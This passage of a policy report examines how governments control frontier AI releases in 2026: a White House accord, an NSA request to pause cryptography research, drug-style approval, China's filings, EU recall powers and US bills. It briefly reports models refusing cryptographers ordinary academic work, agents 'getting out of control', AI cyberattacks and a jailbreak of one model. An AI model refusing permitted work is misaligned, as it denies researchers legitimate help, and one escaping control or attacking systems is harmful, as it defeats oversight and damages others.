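The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. The auditor judges whether the controls work, not whether a particular model should be released. The board committee comes closest to having a veto, because it must ensure that the company fixes problems reported to the committee, which could mean holding a model back. But directors already had authority over their company's products before the accord. The independent committee may make them more likely to use that authority, particularly if an auditor has given a written warning.

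Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks was more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

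On 3 December the White House added deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns, agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to apply. The companies could use that month to agree on the scope of the audits, but they could also hire auditors whose methods suit them.

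The accord leaves the government's review in place. It does not repeal the June order or cancel the August framework, and a month after the signing, officials were still defending the framework's secrecy in court. The accord includes no government testing before release and gives officials no role in choosing early users. A company that has signed it may therefore have to satisfy its own board and auditor under the accord and federal officials under the government's review. Only Nvidia's position is much simpler, to the extent that its models are open, because the August framework exempts open models.

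## The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, officials extended their requests to companies from delaying finished models to pausing a line of research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and the request was already several weeks old, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

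Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who found a shortcut could read messages or forge digital signatures. Patching the software would not fix the underlying weakness, so each affected system would have to switch to a different algorithm. Engineers had already begun one such switch, to *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

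### What alarmed the NSA

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been warning the NSA and CAISI that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and finish it.

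On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, but did not identify the affected algorithms. The NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The Financial Times reported that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking.

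It is unclear whether every company paused. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November not to use the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been responding to the NSA or acting on the company's own judgement.

The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This does not settle whether it requested a pause, since an agency could ask for one in a single area of mathematics without slowing AI in general. But the evidence for the request still comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the request's wording.

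More importantly for releases, VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is right, officials have been refusing releases under a review that they call voluntary. But VandeHei named no models and did not explain what a rejection involved. It could have been anything from a firm refusal to advice that a company chose to take.

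### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI responded together two days after the Times report. In the text that Anthropic (2026) published, they confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They described several precautions:

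- They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models, to stop them helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

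In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's reported request. They used the present tense to describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities and defended the testing as best practice. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interpreted the statement as resistance to limits on American research.

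The safeguards could still have much the same effect as a pause. If they stop a company's internal models from helping with new attacks, most of its researchers can no longer use the models for that work. The company will then have to decide who gets a version without the safeguards. That could leave a small authorised team much like the one the NSA reportedly wanted, although the companies did not say that the NSA would oversee it.

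The White House shared the statement on X. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, added that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The September accord created no regulatory requirements and does not mention pausing research, but Clayton cited it as a commitment that covered how the companies handled their discoveries.

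### Powers that could turn the request into an order

Several US laws let officials keep private information secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications, which the Patent Office can show to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but officials can keep renewing it. An inventor who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

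The Act covers inventions that the government neither paid for nor owns, but it would be of little use here. It takes effect only when someone applies for a patent, and a mathematical discovery is not patentable by itself. If a company keeps its results to itself, the Patent Office has no application to act on.

The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies no matter who did the work. A physicist who designs a bomb at home using only library books has therefore produced information that is secret from the moment of its creation, which lawyers call "born secret".

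The government enforced the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule against a magazine in 1979. *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. The Act covers only nuclear information, and Congress has passed no equivalent for cryptography.

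Ordinary classification is narrower. Under the executive order President Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. An AI company's own mathematics meets none of these conditions. The NSA can classify its own analysis of a company's report, but that does not by itself prevent the company from discussing findings it made independently.

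The small team matters because, if its members held security clearances and worked under a contract with the NSA, their results could count as work produced for the government. Officials could then classify the results, and disclosing them could be a crime. A company that agreed to this arrangement would give the government a power over its research that the government otherwise lacks.

Export controls are the closest thing officials have to a power they could use without the company's agreement. The Commerce Control List already includes technology for defeating encryption, so the Commerce Department could require a licence before a company shared such work with foreign nationals, including those on its own research staff. The regulations exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers intend to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have weakened their claim to this exemption by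 withholding their methods.

Neither company has proposed publishing a working attack on the encryption that banks use. If a company tried to, the government could ask a court to stop it. A court order would be a prior restraint, but this might be one of the rare cases in which officials could prove the direct and immediate harm that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case.

All of these powers restrict what people may disclose, but none gives officials a general power to order a private company to stop working on a mathematical problem. To obtain a pause, the NSA has to rely on the companies' cooperation or on informal pressure like that which OpenAI may have felt over GPT-5.6.

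### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had a similar dispute with universities in the 1970s. Until then, governments had done most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and researchers at MIT soon developed RSA, a practical system based on the idea.

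In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its cryptography conferences might break the arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the agency denied prompting the letter, but the letter still worried the researchers. At a conference at Cornell that October, Hellman presented two students' papers on the advice of a Stanford lawyer, who thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

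The next year the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two private inventions at the NSA's request. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler for radios and telephones, designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders drew public protests, and officials lifted them within months. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the arms export rules to license academics' cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

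Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, wanted authority over cryptography like the government's authority over atomic research. But Inman also wanted to negotiate, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary trial:

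1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography papers before publication.
2. It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member advisory committee for its opinion.
4. The author and the journal could then publish whatever they liked.

Davida was in the group and dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that restrictions were necessary.

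The scheme handled only a few dozen papers in its first two years, and probably around 200 by the end of the decade. The NSA asked for changes to just a handful. Some authors sent their papers to colleagues when they submitted them for review, so the review could improve the final text but not keep those ideas secret.

The review faded without a formal end as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad. In January 1987 the Patent Office, this time at the Army's request, issued a secrecy order on an identification method by three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had already described it at conferences. Officials withdrew the order within days. Two years later Xerox decided not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students at Cornell, on fast encryption software after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it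 online.

Unlike the reported request, the 1981 scheme had public terms and applied to finished papers, so researchers could study whatever they wanted. The NSA also had far less leverage then, because cryptographers needed little more than paper and an ordinary computer. Today many cryptographers want to use frontier models, which a few companies control.

Restrictions at those companies therefore affect people who never received a request. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, University of Michigan cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic announced sweeping further restrictions while Grubbs was writing. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the NSA could gain the control over independent research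 that it has sought at various times for half a century. An academic who was refused would also find it hard to sue. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so the academic would have to show that the government was behind the refusal.

### Slowing discovery or slowing disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. She supports caution about publishing discoveries, particularly when officials and engineers need time to protect systems already in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people can trust an encryption system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded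 a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers have long shared her view of open testing.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave the government itself more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading industry figures and independent experts also insisted that research controls would harm national security. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had called the move to post-quantum algorithms an ideal time for AI to become good at code-breaking. Engineers are still choosing the new algorithms, and a flaw is much easier to deal with before billions of devices depend on them.

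The argument for pausing the research is that replacing encryption algorithms takes years. A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for federal systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so switching algorithms does not protect what they have already collected. Restricting publication helps only if the companies can keep the secret, and spies may be able to steal a result from a company's servers. A pause avoids this risk because there is no result to steal.

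The value of a pause depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. If a hostile government is three years behind, a one-year pause gives banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable systems. If it is already close, a pause mainly keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could do so. But both had some of the strongest models in the world, so this is weaker evidence about laboratories that are further behind.

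A narrower pause would answer much of Goldwasser's objection. Companies could stop developing working attacks on the older algorithms, which are due for replacement anyway, and keep testing the new ones that everyone is about to adopt. The NSA's request reportedly covered cryptography research in general.

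## Approval under published law: medicines in the US, AI in China and the EU

Unlike the NSA's private request, many government controls on products follow published rules. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. In China, companies must file many AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The European Union lets developers release AI models without prior approval, but since 2 August 2026 its executive body, the European Commission, has had the power to make them withdraw a model.

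### A new drug, from first trial to court

Under section 355 of *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the official statute text on govinfo, no one may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The powers formally belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates nearly all of them to the FDA.

Suppose a company has a new drug for migraine. It has to test the drug on people before it can apply for approval, so it sends the FDA its trial plan, the results of earlier laboratory or animal tests and details of how it makes the drug. The trial may begin 30 days later unless officials object. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, this first stage is a "notice of intent" system.

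Officials can stop the trial at any time with a "clinical hold", for example because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. They must confirm the hold in writing and specify the information it is based on. If the company asks in writing for the hold to be lifted, officials must reply with reasons within 30 days.

The company can also ask to meet with officials to agree on the design and size of the main trials, and the agreement goes into the official record. Once testing has begun, officials can change the agreement only if the company consents or if the head of the reviewing division identifies, in writing, a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The company therefore knows what kind of evidence it will need before it pays for the trials.

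The application contains full reports of the trials, the drug's ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Officials must refuse it if the tests do not show that the drug is safe for the uses on the label, or if they have too little information to tell. They must also refuse it if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA can refuse the migraine drug without proving that it is dangerous.

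The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agree to a longer period. The company then has 30 days to ask for the hearing, which must start within another 90 days. If the company filed on 1 January and both sides used all the time allowed, the hearing would open in late October. Officials must issue their decision within 90 days of the deadline for final briefs.

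If the agency still refuses, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The judges must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the refusal normally stays in effect during the appeal. This review is limited, but Congress allows even less for most export control decisions.

### Suspending a drug already on sale

Officials can withdraw an approval, for instance when new data show that the drug is unsafe. They normally have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard first.

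As an exception, if the secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend the approval immediately, but must give the company prompt notice and the opportunity for an expedited hearing. Only the secretary or an acting secretary may use this power, and the order must state the findings behind it.

This provision is the closest match in drug law to the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The product comes off the market before the company can contest the decision, but the company has a right to a hearing and a written document to argue against. Officials still have wide discretion, because the provision does not define an imminent hazard or set a deadline for the hearing, and the section's clause on court appeals lists refusals and withdrawals but not suspensions. A hearing could easily take longer to arrange than the 18 days Fable 5 was offline.

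A similar power over AI would do little against open-weight models, but it would cut off every user of a hosted model at once, whereas patients can finish any supply of a suspended drug they already have at home. Suspending a hosted model would therefore be more effective than suspending a drug if the danger is real, and more damaging if officials are wrong.

### Arguments over an FDA for AI

People have proposed an FDA for AI since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to the FDA's review of drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that the models'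 hacking abilities were a legitimate concern but called government approval the wrong response. The White House soon appeared to soften its position, and the order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

The main argument for copying drug approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. A developer usually knows far more about its model than officials do, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024) also says that the FDA's system meaningfully weighs risks and benefits, whereas AI policy often just assumes that a new product is innovative.

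Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) draws a different lesson from the FDA: a regulator involved at each stage of development is less likely to be surprised at the end. It also cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could similarly require one approval to train a model and another to release its weights or sell access to it.

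*Certified Safe* argues for "earnest consideration" of approval rules for frontier AI, but lists preparations that governments should pursue first. It also notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Those authorisations show that the agency can review AI software, at least when the software has a defined medical use.

The comparison between medicines and frontier models has a serious weakness. The FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and a list would not stop criminals from using the model in other ways.

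AI models are also harder to test than medicines. A drug's side effects tend to show up if enough volunteers take it, but many of the worst uses of a model appear only when someone searches for them. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within days of its launch, despite extensive testing beforehand. An approval process might well have passed Fable 5, in which case the emergency power would have mattered more than the review.

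Mark and Scher favour approval rules in principle but worry about a mismatch between "bureaucratic timelines and AI progress". The FDA's 180 days would be a long wait for developers that release new models every few months. Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because the major questions doctrine makes it risky for an agency to base such a system on an old one.

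Approval also tends to favour companies that can afford it. The AI Now Institute, although broadly sympathetic to FDA-style approval, calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. It also criticises the movement of staff between the agency and the industry, and the company fees that fund reviews. These problems would probably be worse at an AI regulator, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and most of the experts already work for them.

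*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation of this kind. Londoño thinks FDA-style approval would lead to political favouritism and control by the industry, but says the White House's informal system may be worse. If Congress set up the system, officials would have to decide on technical grounds, publish their reasons and let the company appeal. Londoño therefore wants Congress to create a process limited to significant risks.

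Londoño accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and probably expects too much from formal procedure. A hearing and an appeal force officials to put a reason on record, which makes a bad decision easier to expose and sometimes possible to overturn, but they cannot guarantee that the decision is honest.

A narrower licence would meet some of these objections. Congress could require approval only for a few listed dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tests can partly show whether a model poses these dangers, but the regulator would still have to keep the tests up to date and have some way to act when they missed something.

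### China's filing system

China already requires something close to a licence for public AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and several other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, China Daily reports.

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file its service if the service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that the company files through its local cyberspace office. If an app merely sends its users' questions to a model already on the national list, its developer only has to register the app locally. Every live product must display the name of its model and its filing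 or registration number.

A public chatbot will almost always meet the test, because it can discuss politics with anyone who opens it. A model that a steel company used only to schedule its furnaces probably would not. The test concerns influence over the public, whereas Trump's June order concerns hacking ability. A Chinese model that was very good at breaking into computers but available only to a few security firms might therefore attract less attention under these rules than an ordinary chatbot.

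China's filing system puts companies in much the same position as a licensing requirement would, although Digital Policy Alert classes it as a business registration requirement. Companies have to wait for officials before they launch, and the CAC can take down public services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The time filing takes also suggests that it is more than a formality. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months with the help of one-on-one guidance for companies. Simply recording a company's details would hardly take that long or require guidance.

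The system has not kept many products off the market, to judge by the number of services that have completed national filing.

| End of | Services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The first two figures come from Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last figure is the February total plus the 72 services in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. By the end of April the authorities had also registered 530 apps that rely on a filed model.

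Few of these are frontier models. In January, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted 201 filed models in the capital. Developers had made 109 of them by fine-tuning another model on the list (training it further for a particular purpose), and 80 of the 201 served a single industry, such as education or tourism. The filing rules therefore apply to far more companies than the few the US government has dealt with, including small firms with modest chatbots.

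Enforcement became stricter in 2026. Chambers describes sweeps against services that have not filed, especially those that have many users or produce illegal content. App stores must now check that a service complies before listing it. The founder of the service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. By July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a national campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

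The authorities also extended the rules to new kinds of product. In April the CAC and four other departments announced separate measures for services that imitate a human companion. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes the measures as covering a product's whole life, from launch to closure. They took effect in July, and companion services above certain sizes, such as one million registered users, now need a security assessment. Seven AI services that run on the phone itself completed filing the same month, and the national planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

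Published rules help Chinese companies in some ways. A developer can find out which office to approach, what kind of service must file, and which competitors have already filed. An American company trying to learn the terms of the White House framework could not find out any of this.

The rules do much less to restrain the officials. Phrases such as "social mobilisation capabilities" are broad enough to cover nearly any popular service, and officials seem to have wide discretion over which unfiled services to pursue. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company that thinks officials have misused the rules has little chance of beating them in court. Developers have good reason to make their chatbots avoid sensitive subjects altogether, without waiting to be told which ones. American judges fear that licensing systems for speech will cause this kind of self-censorship.

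### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but it puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that the European Commission can enforce. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's guide to its powers, developers of these models must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its risks.

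Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed a code of practice on how to meet these duties. Meta had not done so by May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to start with informal technical talks. If they don't settle the matter, the Commission's powers increase in steps:

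1. It can require the developer to hand over documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. It can request changes, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses.

In the second step, officials can demand extensive access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the demand must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, lets officials ask for the model's weights and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so it cannot see which tests they run.

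*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission remove a model from the market "where necessary and appropriate", a loose standard. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is harsher. A court might well expect comparable evidence. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments on systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

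The article calls all of this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer in writing and can see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts.

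The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's introductory text (*Recital 169*). A developer could therefore challenge a recall without first defying it and waiting for a fine.

Complying with an EU recall would also be simpler than complying with Lutnick's letter. The recall would apply only to the European market, where a developer can block most users by location without checking anyone's nationality. Customers elsewhere would keep their access.

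### Urgent orders before release

The detailed procedure, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also contains an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It needs to find only that the developer appears, on a first examination, to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding).

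This is as close as the EU comes to blocking a release in advance. Besides finding a model dangerous, officials must point to a rule that the developer seems to have broken. That requirement may be easy to meet in practice, since failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach.

The legal basis for the Commission's power to issue interim orders is open to question. The Commission wrote the power into an implementing regulation, and the Act's articles on evaluations, requested measures and fines do not mention interim orders. The Act lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. A developer whose launch was blocked could argue that a power to block models goes beyond such arrangements and safeguards. The Commission would probably answer that it needs interim orders to make its other powers effective. The dispute would resemble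 the one over Lutnick's letter, except that the developer could take it to court in the ordinary way.

### Dates, amendments and the first cases

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 come under full enforcement only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

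The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change these powers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

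The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers had to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

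In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews called this an investigation, but on 4 December Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the two companies were still only expected to face investigations.

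A shortage of staff may be one reason for the slow pace. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a Pour Demain study that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A small unit can send a letter quickly but would struggle to evaluate several frontier models at once, or to defend a recall in court against a company with far more experts.

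Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face shows why a recall might be the wrong remedy. It came from models that OpenAI was still testing, and withdrawing a model from European customers would not have changed how the company ran its tests.

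## The bills in Congress that would let the government block a model

No US law gives officials a power like the EU's to have an AI model withdrawn. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted four proposals to create such a power, but none had become law. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence in the strict sense, with developers needing approval before release. The other three would let officials stop a model without requiring every developer to get permission first.

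### Licensing proposals before 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Congress enacted neither proposal. The federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS.

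In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its stated purpose was to give Congress empirical data on which to base later rules. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, developers could not have deployed certain high-compute models without complying with an Energy Department testing programme, and the penalty for violations was at least $1 million a day. The bill was closer to compulsory testing than to a licence, since a developer had to take part in the programme but not necessarily get a good result.

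The 2026 proposals go further.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government tests and federal safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | The government |
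| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | A working means of shutting the system down | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The FRONTIER Act began as a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas the comparable state laws capped the total at $1 million to $3 million. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI recommended that Congress not pass the draft as written, but described a similar bill with narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers as potentially "an excellent first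 step".

Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with a shorter bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most duties depend on the developer's size as well:

- A "large" frontier developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
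- A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring those models under the Act.

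A large developer would still decide whether to release a model, but it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and makes that decision. It must also follow the framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The Under Secretary has 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and must hold public notice and comment before setting them. The export control statute exempted Lutnick's June letter from notice and comment.

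The July bill requires evaluators of the very large companies to be licensed. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to report problems, even though they cannot stop a release themselves.

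The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart" that also includes a powerful emergency authority. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the bill lists, such as help with a cyber or biological weapon that is "not publicly available", a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

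This definition would have changed the argument over Fable 5 in June. Officials would have had to explain how Amazon's jailbreak could lead to damage on that scale. Anthropic could have replied that other public models gave the same help. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model", so officials could have answered that help available from GPT-5.5 did not count in Fable's favor. The two sides could still have disagreed about whether Fable met the standard, but they would have known what the standard was.

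Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it less prescriptive than the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

The July bill would override state law for three functions. In a statement published by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Under the later bills, a developer could satisfy federal officials and still break a stricter California law.

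### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

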